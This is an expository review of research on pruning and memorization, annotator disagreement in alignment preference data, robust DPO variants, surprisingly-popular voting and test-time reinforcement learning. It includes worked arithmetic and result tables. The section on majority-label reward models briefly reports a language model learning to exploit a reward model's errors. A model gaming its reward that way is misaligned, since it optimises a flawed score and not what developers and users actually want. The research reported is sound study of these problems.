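In weight pruning, a developer trains a model and then reduces its capacity, rather than fitting the data to that capacity. This typically means setting the parameters closest to zero to exactly zero. Pruning is meant to make the model cheaper to run, but it may also erase whatever those parameters stored.

Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, looked for the images that pruning affects most. They trained many image classifiers with and without pruning and picked out the images whose most common prediction differed between the two groups. Pruning hardly changed overall accuracy, but it sharply reduced accuracy on these images and disproportionately harmed the long tail of rare examples.

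The affected images were more often atypical or noisy, and people found them harder to classify too. Pruning therefore affects the same mixture of rare, ambiguous and mislabelled examples that Feldman and Zhang found among memorized images. If the recorded label was wrong, forgetting it may be an improvement, so a changed prediction doesn't by itself mean that the model has lost knowledge.

For language models, the clearest comparison is between recalling facts stored in the parameters and using facts supplied in the prompt. In *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models*, Jin, Clement and colleagues (2023) found that removing more than about 30% of a model's weights substantially reduced its recall of facts from training. The model largely kept its ability to use information in the prompt even with 60–70% removed. Training a smaller model from the start had a similar effect, as the capacity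 argument predicts. A test that supplies the relevant passage could therefore make a heavily pruned model look intact even after it has lost many facts.

Some of those facts may still be in the model. Calderon and colleagues showed that models often store facts they can't recall directly, and pruning could damage recall before it damages storage. Asking a pruned model to complete the original passage, as well as to answer questions about it, would help distinguish lost recall from lost storage.

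### Losing the wording and losing the fact

Privacy and copyright researchers often want a model to forget because they worry that it will reproduce its training text word for word. They test for this by giving the model the start of a training passage and checking whether it continues the passage exactly. If it does, the passage is called extractable.

*Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (October 2026) reduces extractable text by removing attention heads, the parts of a language model that let it use earlier tokens to predict the next one. The study used GPT-2-XL and two Pythia models, all openly available. It chose which heads to remove by their effect on either perplexity on Wikipedia text or accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a story passage.

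Removing heads chosen by their effect on Wikipedia text reduced the number of extractable passages while keeping perplexity on that text the same or improving it. This method removed more heads than choosing them by their effect on LAMBADA, and it reduced extraction more. Removing heads at random sometimes reduced extraction even further, but only because the damaged model could barely predict text. Random removal raised GPT-2-XL's perplexity from 10.08 to 146.82, and in the LAMBADA version of the experiment it lowered the model's accuracy from 61% to 20%.

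These results show that a model can lose much of its verbatim memory and still predict ordinary text well, but not that it keeps its facts. The answers to LAMBADA questions depend mostly on the passage in the prompt, and errors on obscure names and dates barely change average perplexity. The heads were also chosen to preserve performance on these tests, so good scores on them are weaker evidence than good scores on an unrelated test.

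Verbatim recall is much easier to disrupt than recall of a fact, because one wrong token anywhere in the passage breaks it. Suppose a model gets each token of a memorized passage right with probability 0.99, independently. It then reproduces 50 tokens in a row 61% of the time and a two-token name 98% of the time. If pruning lowers the probability to 0.97, exact reproduction falls to 22%, but the name is still right 94% of the time. The amount of extractable text can therefore fall sharply while the model loses almost no facts. A model can also lose a fact that it learned from many paraphrases without becoming any worse at reciting passages.

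The two kinds of memory seem to overlap in practice. Goodfire's *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature* describes looking for memorization in a trained model by measuring how quickly the loss changes when the parameters move in different directions. Merullo and colleagues used these measurements in the accompanying paper, *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025), to remove the parts of the weights most associated with recitation. The edited models recited much less training text, but they also got worse at arithmetic and at answering factual questions from memory. They could still answer questions when the prompt contained the relevant text, and their logical reasoning was largely preserved.

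## Disagreeing annotators in alignment data

After a language model has learned from web text, developers train it further to give helpful and safe answers, a stage called alignment. Much of this training relies on people's judgements of the model's answers. Several people often judge the same item, so the raw data record how many disagree with the majority. Developers usually remove that information before training.

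### From comparisons to a reward

In the standard set-up, an annotator reads a prompt and two answers and picks the better answer. A reward model then learns to give every answer a score, r, that predicts these choices:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

The loss is the usual cross-entropy, so it depends only on the gap between the two scores. The developer then trains the language model to produce answers that score highly, and penalizes it for moving too far from its starting point.

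Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. It calculates the score from the model's own probabilities:

r_A = β log[π(A)/π₀(A)].

Here π(A) is the probability of answer A under the model in training, π₀(A) is its probability under the starting model, and β controls how close the model stays to the starting model. The loss has the same form as before, so the reward-gap arithmetic applies to both methods.

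### Where disagreement disappears

The most common way to handle disagreement is a majority vote. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes it as standard practice for reward models. Averaging has a similar effect. NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 dataset at first contained only mean scores, according to *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), and the individual ratings came later.

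Other developers set an agreement threshold and drop whatever falls below it. The original HelpSteer2 left out examples with high disagreement. *Omni-Reward* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, removed 15% of its samples because the annotators reached no consensus. Developers can also drop raters who often disagree with the rest. This removes people who click at random, but it can also remove the only doctor in a group of laypeople rating medical answers.

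Loss-based filters remove individual preference pairs. One method trains reward models on the dataset and drops the pairs with the smallest reward margin for the recorded winner. Since a smaller margin means a higher loss, this is small-loss selection applied to preferences. *ROPO* (2024) filters out 20% of pairs as noisy. It also finds that DPO struggles to distinguish noisy pairs from clean ones when people's preferences are close to evenly split.

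### Ten votes on one pair

Suppose seven of ten annotators prefer answer A and three prefer B. If the developer trains on all ten votes, the average loss is lowest when σ(r_A − r_B) is 0.7, which makes r_A − r_B equal to ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. The loss is then 0.36 on each majority vote and 1.20 on each minority vote, so a loss-based filter would drop the three minority votes first.

A majority vote instead records "A is better", just as it would if all ten annotators had agreed. The loss on that label keeps falling as the gap grows, so no finite gap minimizes it. The gap's final size depends on when training stops and on what the model learns from other pairs.

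Keeping the votes doesn't guarantee that the final model reflects them. At the optimum of the usual training objective, the odds of producing A rather than B are multiplied by e^(gap/β), where gap is the difference between their rewards and β sets the penalty for moving away from the starting model. If both answers were equally likely before training and β is 1, the model produces them in the ratio 7 to 3. If β is 0.1, the ratio is (7/3)¹⁰, or about 4,800 to 1. The reward model still records the disagreement, but users would almost never see answer B.

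*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared reward models trained on vote shares with models trained on majority labels. Vote shares produced smaller gaps, as the arithmetic predicts. Majority labels sometimes improved accuracy but tended to make the predicted probabilities less reliable. With 3-billion-parameter models trained on the PersonalLLM dataset, accuracy on a separate preference benchmark was almost the same (59.2% with vote shares and 59.5% with majority labels), but the average loss was 0.73 with vote shares and 1.25 with majority labels. Giving every answer a 50% chance would have given a loss of 0.69, so the majority-trained model was badly overconfident. When reward models trained on another dataset were used to train a language model, the majority-trained one soon led to worse answers, because the language model learned to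 exploit its errors.

### Conservative and robust DPO

Two variants of DPO keep every pair but allow for wrong labels. Both assume a flip rate ε, the probability that a recorded preference is the reverse of the true one. Let L(A, B) be the ordinary DPO loss when the data record A as the winner. Conservative DPO mixes in the loss for the opposite label:

L_cons = (1 − ε) L(A, B) + ε L(B, A).

*C2-DPO* (2025) points out that this is the same as training on a soft target of 1 − ε for A and ε for B. When ε is 0.1, the loss is lowest when the model gives the recorded winner a 90% probability, which corresponds to a gap of 2.2. If the gap grows larger than that, training pushes it back down.

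Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, object that this loss is biased, because its average over random flips differs from the loss on clean labels. Their robust DPO subtracts the opposite loss instead of adding it:

L_rob = [(1 − ε) L(A, B) − ε L(B, A)] / (1 − 2ε).

If A is truly better, the recorded preference is A with probability 1 − ε and B with probability ε. Averaging over these two cases cancels the L(B, A) terms, and the L(A, B) terms sum to L(A, B). The correction makes the loss vary more from sample to sample, so robust DPO needs roughly 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many comparisons as DPO on clean data. That is about 1.6 times as many at a flip rate of 10% and 25 times at 40%.

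The two losses treat the 70/30 split very differently. If the developer trains on individual votes and a share p of them favours A, the target probability for A is p(1 − ε) + (1 − p)ε under conservative DPO and (p − ε)/(1 − 2ε) under robust DPO.

| Training data and loss | Target probability for A | Fitted gap |
|---|---|---|
| All votes, ordinary DPO | 70% | 0.85 |
| All votes, conservative, ε = 0.1 | 66% | 0.66 |
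| All votes, robust, ε = 0.1 | 75% | 1.10 |
| All votes, robust, ε = 0.3 | 100% | No limit |
| Majority label, ordinary DPO | 100% | No limit |
| Majority label, conservative, ε = 0.1 | 90% | 2.20 |
| Majority label, conservative, ε = 0.3 | 70% | 0.85 |

With ε at 0.1, robust DPO in effect treats a 70/30 split among annotators as a 75/25 split altered by random label flips. With ε at 0.3, it treats the whole minority as error. Conservative DPO with ε at 0.3 gets the correct 70/30 split from the majority label, but only by coincidence, because it sets the same 70% target for pairs on which all annotators agreed.

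Chowdhury and colleagues tested the losses on film reviews, using a sentiment classifier as the true reward and reversing 40% of the preferences at random. After 1,000 training steps, the average reward was 0.88 with ordinary DPO, 0.83 with conservative DPO and 0.99 with robust DPO. Ordinary DPO trained on clean labels also reached 0.99. In a dialogue task with a 7-billion-parameter model and an assumed flip rate of 10%, robust DPO improved the win rate over the starting model by 51%, compared with 46% for ordinary DPO and 39% for conservative DPO.

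### When the flips are not random

In the film-review experiment, the flips were random by design. The proof behind robust DPO also requires random flips, with the same flip rate, below one half, for every pair. Disagreements between annotators rarely meet these conditions.

Suppose three of ten raters always prefer short answers, and a third of the pairs compare a short answer with a long one. The vote splits 70/30 on those pairs and is unanimous on the rest. If the developer counts each minority vote as a flip, the average flip rate is 10%. Robust DPO with ε set to 0.1 then treats the 70/30 split as 75/25. Collecting more votes won't change this, because the same people dissent every time.

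The result is worse when the majority is wrong. Suppose 10% of pairs contain a subtle factual mistake that 70% of raters miss, while on the other 90% of pairs only about 3% of votes are wrong. The average flip rate is again about 10%. But on the difficult pairs it is 70%, well above the limit of one half, and robust DPO raises the target for the wrong answer from 70% to 75%. Developers usually choose ε by testing several values on held-out comparisons. Those comparisons contain the same mistakes, so the test can't reveal the problem.

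*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) describes the noise in preference data as instance-dependent, with more disagreement on complex or ambiguous prompts. Its estimates of the noise rate in public datasets range from minor to nearly 50%. These figures are the share of examples that a detector flags, so they can include differences of taste as well as mistakes.

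### Why annotators prefer different answers

Zhang and colleagues examined how much disagreement comes from mistakes. They obtained the individual judgements behind two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. MultiPref has four annotators for each of 10,000 pairs, and HelpSteer2 has three to five for each of 12,000. They counted a pair as diverging if annotators disagreed about which answer was better, leaving out pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference. 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverged. Annotators had strong preferences on both sides in 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs.

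They then classified samples of diverging pairs by hand. A pair could have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear task | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| What the model is capable of | 4% | 4% |
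| Whether to refuse | 5% | 4% |
| How to refuse | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in the answers | 14% | 24% |

Most of these disagreements are about what makes a good answer. Some people want a 50-word reply about gold and silver necklaces, and others want 350 words. When a prompt asks the model to pretend to be a database server, one annotator may expect it to describe itself and another may expect a command line.

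The last row refers to errors by the language model, which annotators can miss or consider unimportant. For example, one answer recommended the Sieve of Eratosthenes, which finds prime numbers, for finding a generator of a group in number theory. The samples were small, but if they are representative, errors in the answers play a part in roughly 5–6% of all pairs in each dataset (14% of 39%, and 24% of 24%). These are the pairs on which a minority of annotators is most likely to be right about a fact.

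### What reward models do with divided pairs

A reward model could in principle give divided pairs a small gap and agreed pairs a large one. Zhang and colleagues trained models with 8 billion parameters and found that the gaps on divided pairs were about as large as on pairs with high agreement, even when they trained on every vote. On MultiPref, training on all the votes lowered the average probability for the preferred answer on high-agreement pairs from 79% to 67%, so the model had become less certain in general, not specifically where people disagreed. A model that fits the earlier example pair exactly learns the gap of 0.85, but on a new pair it has to predict from the text that people would disagree.

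The AUC here measures how well a model ranks pairs that annotators disagreed on above pairs they agreed on. Models that gave each answer a single score had AUCs of 0.40 to 0.49, slightly worse than chance. Models that predicted a mean and a spread for each answer reached 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2, and a model that predicted the full distribution of ratings reached 0.65 on HelpSteer2. Predicting the spread did not reduce accuracy, but an AUC of 0.6 is still a weak signal.

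Comparisons alone don't determine how widely people's ratings of an answer vary. If the ratings have means μ and standard deviations s, the predicted probability that answer A is preferred to answer B depends only on (μ_A − μ_B)/√(s_A² + s_B²), which stays the same if all the means and standard deviations double. Fang and colleagues fix the scale by adding two labels to each answer, for whether its quality is above a low threshold and whether it is above a high one. Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 1, and half of people's ratings of an answer are above 1, so its mean is 1. If 84% of ratings are above 0, the standard deviation is 1, but if only 69% are, it is 2. This method improved accuracy and calibration in most of their tests. However, the threshold labels came from other AI models, so the learned spread may partly reflect those models' uncertainty rather than disagreement among people.

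Automated evaluation hides disagreement too. Zhang and colleagues found that a language model acting as a judge picked a winner in 74% of MultiPref pairs on which annotators disagreed, about as often as when they agreed. When annotators disagreed about whether the model should have refused a request, the judge favoured the compliant answer in 68% of cases and the refusal in 18%. It would therefore give lower scores to a model trained to refuse whenever some people want a refusal.

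### Asking annotators to defend their labels

Vote counts can't distinguish a mistaken label from a genuine disagreement. To tell them apart, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) asked the annotators in *VARIERR NLI*. The task was natural language inference, in which people read a premise, assume it is true, and decide whether a second statement is true (entailment), false (contradiction) or neither (neutral).

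In the first round, four trained annotators gave each of 500 items one or more labels and wrote a one-sentence explanation for every label, producing 1,933 explanations. At least a month later, the same four people saw all the explanations for each item, without names, and judged whether each one made sense for its label. They made 7,732 judgements. A label counts as an error if none of the people who gave it still accepts their own explanation.

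In one item, the premise is that a newspaper's price for preprints might be as low as 5 or 6 cents, and the statement is that they can cost as much as $5. Two annotators chose "neutral" because the premise gives no maximum price, and both stood by that choice. Another chose "entailment" and the fourth chose "contradiction", but both later rejected their own explanations, so "neutral" is the only valid label. On other items, several labels remained valid because the annotators who chose them still defended them.

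The first round produced 878 labels, counting each label once per item, and the annotators withdrew 129 (14.7%) of them. The remaining 749 labels average 1.5 per item, so the annotators considered much of the variation to be disagreement rather than error. Keeping one label per item by majority vote would have removed about 250 labels that at least one annotator still defended.

This definition of error misses mistakes that annotators stubbornly defend, and it counts a sound minority view as an error if the annotator who holds it gives in to the others. In the newspaper example, two of the three colleagues accepted the explanation for "contradiction" even though its author didn't. If a label's validity had depended on colleagues rather than authors, only 642 labels would have counted as valid instead of 749.

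The four annotators also differ in consistent ways. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) finds that they favour different labels and that some pairs agree more than others, patterns that random label flips would not produce.

### How well detectors find the withdrawn labels

Weber-Genzel and colleagues then tested whether automatic methods could find the 129 errors by ranking all 878 labels from most to least suspect. Average precision is 100% if every error ranks above every valid label.

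| Ranking by | Average precision | Errors in the top 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 14.7% | 15 |
| GPT-3.5 | 17.6% | 21 |
| Average probability during training | 22.8% | 24 |
| GPT-4 | 31.3% | 46 |
| Votes of 100 crowdworkers | 32.5% | 35 |
| Votes of the four annotators | 40.8% | 42 |
| Colleagues' judgements of explanations | 46.5% | 47 |

The third method applies the idea of small-loss selection, using a small model trained on the labels, and was only modestly better than chance. GPT-4 did much better, but unlike the small model, it could read the explanations. Counting the annotators' votes did better still, partly because a label that three annotators gave counts as an error only if all three withdraw it, so labels with many votes rarely count as errors. The best result, 50.4%, came from ranking labels by votes and using the small model's probabilities to break ties.

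A filter that deletes the labels near the top of these lists would also delete valid ones. Of the 100 labels GPT-4 ranked as most suspect, 54 were valid, and at least 43 of those came from items with more than one valid label. Deleting all 100 would have removed about a third of the errors, but even more valid labels. GPT-4 is an old model, and newer ones may well do better.

*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared 13 language models with human coders and found that the models disagreed with people mainly on texts that also divided people. This suggests why language models tend to flag contested labels. A developer who removes labels that a language model rejects will therefore remove a disproportionate share from contested items. Which labels are removed also depends on the model. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026), pairs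 of language models gave conflicting safety labels to 10–20% of samples.

### Training on the cleaned labels

In *EVADE*, Zuo, Plank and Peng (2025) tested whether removing the withdrawn labels produces a better classifier. They trained small models on the VariErr labels and compared their predictions with the votes of 100 crowdworkers on other items. KL divergence measures how far the predicted label shares are from the crowd's (lower is better), and F1 scores the predicted labels.

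| Training labels (RoBERTa model) | F1 | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| All first-round labels | 0.625 | 0.167 |
| Without labels the annotators withdrew | 0.613 | 0.247 |
| Without labels a 70-billion-parameter Llama model rejected | 0.676 | 0.181 |

Removing the labels that people had themselves withdrawn worsened both F1 and the match with the crowd's label shares. Removing the labels that Llama rejected improved F1 but not the match. This may be partly because training gave equal weight to every label left on an item, so removing one of two labels cut its share from 50% to zero, even if a tenth of the crowd would have chosen it.

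A model that avoids a common mistake gets a worse score, as with validation loss on web text, so these results don't show that the withdrawn labels were right. Zuo and colleagues warn that their method could pass on the language models' biases and marginalize minority perspectives, and they suggest keeping low-scoring labels for further review.

*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition to predict disagreement that used VariErr. Systems had to predict either the share of each label or each annotator's choices. The competition used only the first-round labels, so it rewarded systems for predicting annotators' mistakes as well as their real disagreements.

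### Removing suspect preferences

In *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li (2025) compared 13 ways of cleaning preference data on four datasets. They trained language models with DPO on the original and cleaned versions, then scored the models' answers with a reward model they had not used for cleaning. The best method removed every pair for which at least four of six existing reward models preferred the answer that the annotators had rejected.

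| Treatment | Anthropic-HH | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| Smallest reward gaps removed | 6.33 | 3.89 | 6.48 | 6.53 |
| GPT-4o disagrees, pair removed | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
| Committee disagrees, pair removed | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Committee disagrees, label reversed | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |

Reversing the suspect labels did worse than removing the pairs on all four datasets, and worse than no cleaning on three of them. Yeh and Li inspected 50 of the flagged pairs in HelpSteer2 and found that many had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request for product descriptions without product data, so these pairs would not have been useful with either label. Some of the other flagged pairs had correct labels, so reversing them introduced errors.

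Removal improves results by this measure, but the measure doesn't show whether the committee discarded dissenting preferences. If the committee and the scoring model both learned the majority's tastes, removing pairs that reflect a minority's tastes would raise the score. Yeh and Li acknowledge that preference data have no ground truth, so they can't count how many sound pairs each method wrongly removed.

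### Disputes of fact

When annotators disagree about whether an answer is correct, at most one side is right, and it can be the minority. Suppose five annotators compare a correct answer with a more fluent one that contains a subtle mistake. Each has an independent 30% chance of noticing the mistake, and anyone who misses it prefers the fluent answer. At least one annotator notices it 83% of the time, but a majority notices it only 16% of the time. In about two thirds of these comparisons, the raw data therefore contain the correct judgement, but taking the majority vote discards it.

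Keeping the vote shares would reduce the damage, but the model would still learn to prefer the wrong answer. The remedy is to check the fact, or to ask the dissenters for their reasons, as VariErr does. Some methods need information that annotators don't normally provide. The surprisingly popular method, for example, also asks people to predict how others will answer.

### Disputes of taste and value

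If one annotator prefers a short answer and another prefers a long one, neither label is an error, and further checking won't reveal a single correct one. The same is true of much disagreement about what is offensive and when a model should refuse. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) distinguishes this kind of disagreement, which comes from people's beliefs and experiences, from noise caused by inattention or unclear instructions. It recommends recording the disagreement and fixing the causes of the noise.

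Genuine disagreement and labelling mistakes can look alike. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) studied posts that three annotators had labelled as hateful or merely offensive, and found that classifiers trained on majority labels were overconfident on the posts where annotators disagreed. But it acknowledges that a 2–1 split could mean that one person misread the post. If three annotators each independently mislabel 10% of clear-cut items with two options, 27% of those items will split 2–1 even though nobody really disagrees.

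*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that annotators often have only weak preferences, or none, until someone asks them to choose. A near-even vote between two answers can therefore mean that two groups disagree strongly or that nobody cares. A reward model that gives each answer a single score would learn the same small gap between the scores in both cases.

*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) uses annotators' backgrounds to separate systematic disagreement from noise. If people with a similar background tend to give the same unusual label, its statistical model keeps the label, while removing those that look like noise. On synthetic data, this recovered the true labels better than traditional ways of combining votes. The method should work best for differences between groups that the developer has recorded. Labels from a lone dissenter could still look like noise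 if no similar annotators are in the data. Developers also need the background information, and *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* reports that makers of major models have almost stopped publishing any such information since 2022.

*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) goes further in arguing that models should learn each user's preferences. This would suit disagreements about length, format and style, which are the most common kinds in Zhang and colleagues' samples. It would handle factual disputes poorly, because a user who holds a popular misconception would get an answer that confirms it.

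## Methods for finding a correct minority answer

Vote counts don't show whether the minority is right, so a method that sides with a minority needs other information. VariErr collected it by having annotators defend their labels. Other methods use people's predictions of one another's answers, give more weight to accurate voters or reliable sources, or check the claim itself.

### Predicting the vote

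Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, proposed adding one question to a vote. Each person answers and also predicts how many others will give each answer. The method picks the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that more people gave than the group predicted.

The main example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people wrongly say yes, and those who say no probably know that the capital is Harrisburg. Suppose 35% say no. The "yes" voters expect 23% of people to say no, and the "no" voters expect 28%, so the average prediction is about 25%. "No" gets 10 points more than people expected, so the method picks it.

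To see why the predictions fall short, suppose everyone knows that 35% of people would say no if Philadelphia weren't the capital, and 15% would say no if it were. Nobody is certain which case is real, so every prediction lies between 15% and 35%. Someone who thinks there is a 40% chance that Philadelphia isn't the capital predicts 0.4 × 35% + 0.6 × 15% = 23%. Philadelphia isn't the capital, so the real figure is 35% and the average prediction must be lower. If it were the capital, the real figure would be 15% and the average prediction would be higher.

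Weighting votes by confidence can't replace these predictions. Prelec and colleagues prove this with two imaginary questions on which two thirds of people vote yes with 67% confidence and one third vote no with 83% confidence. On the first question, 95% of people would vote yes if yes were correct, and 67% would if no were correct. On the second, the figures are 67% and 17%. The votes and confidences are identical, but a 67% yes vote means that the correct answer is no to the first question and yes to the second.

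### What the guarantee requires

Prelec and colleagues prove that the method finds the correct answer to a two-option question under these conditions:

- The number of voters is unlimited, and some of them vote for the wrong answer.
- Each voter has private evidence, which is independent of the other voters' evidence once the true answer is fixed.
- Voters know how common each kind of evidence would be under either answer, and they apply Bayes' rule correctly.
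- Voters choose the answer they consider more likely.

The method tolerates some departures from this ideal, and still works if people predict only the vote they would expect if their own answer were right. But people who find the prediction too hard and guess 50% push the result towards the majority answer. Dependence between voters is a more serious problem. Chen, Mueller-Frank and Pai (2021), in *The Wisdom of the Crowd and Higher-Order Beliefs*, allow some correlation in their method, but warn that even this weaker condition is implausible when everyone relies on the same few noisy news sources. If the available evidence points to the wrong answer, even a perfect summary of it will be wrong.

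With more than two options, several answers can get more votes than people predicted. Prelec and colleagues extend the method to this case by assuming that the people who choose an answer give it a higher probability than anyone else does. *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (2021) points out that the extension also requires each voter to predict a percentage for every option. *Eliciting Thinking Hierarchy without a Prior* (2021) avoids percentages by asking people only what answers they think others will give, which also suits open-ended questions.

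Chen and colleagues' own method handles any fixed number of options. People state how likely they think each option is and what they expect the group's average to be. Suppose one person gives a claim an 80% chance and expects an average of 64%, while another gives it 30% and expects 54%. If each person's expectation is a mix of the average when the claim is true and the average when it is false, weighted by how likely that person thinks each case is, those two averages must be 68% and 48%. If the actual average is 52%, it is closer to 48%, so the method classifies the claim as false even though the group's average is above 50%.

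### Results with people

Prelec and colleagues tested their method on 490 questions and found that it made 21% fewer errors than majority voting. It made 48% fewer errors on questions about state capitals, but only 14% fewer on general knowledge. On most general-knowledge questions, the average prediction was between 40% and 60%, which limited how much the method could improve on majority voting.

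The art questions show how a majority can be less accurate than its individual members. Art professionals judged whether modern works would sell for more than $30,000. For a work worth $100,000, an average professional had a 30% chance of being right, but the majority was right only 10% of the time. Each professional could reasonably assume that expensive works are rare, but a vote counts that shared assumption once per person. The surprisingly popular method in effect lowered the share of votes needed to judge a work expensive from 50% to about 25%.

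*Does the “surprisingly popular” method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?* (Rutchick, Ross and colleagues, 2020) tested the method on future events and compared its predictions with forecasts from the website FiveThirtyEight.

| Voters and events | Majority vote | Surprisingly popular | FiveThirtyEight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, 216 football games | 53.9% | 51.4% | 62.0% |
| Students with the best football test scores | 59.0% | 60.2% | 62.0% |
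| Online workers, 110 election races | 79.1% | 80.0% | 86.4% |
| Online workers who called themselves experts | 77.3% | 71.8% | 86.4% |
| Online workers with the best politics test scores | 79.6% | 82.7% | 86.4% |
| Mostly basketball fans, 465 games | 65.9% | 67.3% | 68.2% |

The method narrowly beat majority voting in all three groups whose knowledge had been tested. Self-declared expertise was not an adequate substitute for testing. Among the best-scoring students, the margin was two and a half games, counting each tie as half a game.

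Chen and colleagues asked 199 people to place each of 20 digital artworks in one of four price ranges. Their method chose the right range for 5 works, while picking the range with the highest average probability was right for 3. When the choice was only between the lower two and upper two ranges, their method was right for 12 works and the surprisingly popular method was right for 10, the number expected from random guessing.

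### A panel of five annotators

Alignment datasets often have only three to five annotators per item, while the theorem assumes an unlimited number. Suppose four of five annotators choose answer A and predict that 10% of people will choose B, while the fifth chooses B. If the fifth has spotted a subtle mistake in A and expects only 20% to choose B, the average prediction is 12%. B's actual share of 20% is higher, so the method picks B. If the fifth has instead misread the question and expects 90% to choose B, the average prediction is 26%, which is above B's share, so the method picks A.

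The predictions can therefore separate an informed dissenter from a confused one, which a vote count can't do. But the outcome depends entirely on one person's prediction. The method would also select the answer of someone who knows their taste is unusual, or of someone who clicked the wrong button but predicted the vote sensibly. On a panel this small, a surprisingly popular answer is a good reason to check the item, but not to change its label.

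### Language models as voters

Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, adapted the surprisingly popular method to groups of language models. Instead of asking each model for a prediction, they used the models' answers to many questions to calculate how often one model gives an answer when another gives the same or a different one. They proved that, in their setting, the correct answer's expected lead is smaller under the surprisingly popular method than under majority voting. In a simulation with four models that were right 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% of the time on two-option questions, accuracy was 85.1% with majority voting and 79.9% with the surprisingly popular method.

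Ai and colleagues suggest that language models share fewer systematic biases than people do, which leaves less for the method to correct. Their version also lacks the question-specific predictions that are key to the original. Its predictions are averages over all the questions, whereas people who know about Harrisburg can predict that this particular question will fool others.

When the models' accuracies are known, the best approach is to give each model a weight of

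w = ln[(K − 1)x / (1 − x)],

where x is its accuracy and K is the number of options. With four options, a model that is right 90% of the time has a weight of 3.3 and one that is right 60% of the time has a weight of 1.5, so one strong model outvotes two weak ones. Ai and colleagues estimate the accuracies from how often the models agree, without using correct answers. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, this raised the accuracy of four models' combined answers from 89.3% to 90.4%.

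Another comparison used 13,886 MMLU questions on which at least two of the four models chose the same wrong option. Majority voting got 17.2% of these right and the weighted vote 24.8%. The correct answer could get at most two votes, enough only for a tie, so much of the gain probably came from breaking ties in favor of more accurate models. Estimating accuracy from agreement also makes a model look less accurate when it is right and the others share a mistake.

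Votes are more informative when the voters make different mistakes. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) used several models to choose among 12 answers that one model had written. On seven benchmarks, this was 0.5 to 20 percentage points more accurate than taking that one model's most common answer, and the paper attributes the gain to less correlated errors. Letting models discuss a question first can remove that advantage. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026), which studied models with up to 9 billion parameters, found that groups of certain models come to agree confidently on false claims.

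### Training on a model's own majority answer

Some developers go further and use a model's most common answer as its training label. *TTRL* (2025) introduced test-time reinforcement learning, in which the model answers an unlabelled question many times and training rewards every response that matches the most common answer. The paper reports that the trained model can become more accurate than the majority votes it learned from.

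More samples make the majority answer more stable, but not necessarily more accurate. Suppose a question has two answers and each sample has a 60% chance of being right. The majority is right 79% of the time with 15 samples and about 95% with 65. If each sample has a 40% chance, the majority is right only 21% and about 5% of the time, respectively. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove this pattern for two-answer questions in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*. They add that a wrong majority generally can't be detected without outside information, because it can win by as large a margin as a right one. Their method makes training more cautious when the vote is close, which limits errors from unlucky sampling but not errors from the model consistently favoring a wrong answer.

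Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, followed individual problems through this kind of training. Across three models and two mathematics benchmarks, the models already reliably solved 44.5% of the problems. They newly learned 0.7%, and they got worse at 21.6%. On the MATH-500 benchmark, overall accuracy rose for every model:

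| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Problems learned | Problems that got worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 3 billion parameters | 43.9% | 52.1% | 0.2% | 53.8% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 77.2% | 81.0% | 0.6% | 13.8% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 52.9% | 89.1% | 0.4% | 0.8% |

The damage did not show in the average because the models became more consistent on problems they could already solve. In the Llama model, 41.1% of samples were correct while the majority answers were still changing, but only 3.3% were correct once those answers had settled. With 64 samples per problem, that is a drop from about 26 correct samples to 2. Training the model on its own votes nearly eliminated correct answers that had sometimes been the majority.

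### Keeping or recovering the minority answer

While a problem's majority answer keeps changing, Lin and colleagues' method gives that answer a smaller reward and gives a small reward to any other answer with at least a quarter of the samples. If an answer that once had competition becomes dominant, the method skips some updates on that problem. With the Llama model, this cut the share of problems that got worse from 60.2% to 28.0% and raised average accuracy on four benchmarks from 24.1% to 29.2%. The method helps preserve minority answers but doesn't identify the correct one, since it rewards right and wrong minority answers alike. It also gives no reward to a correct answer that has already fallen to 2 of 64 samples.

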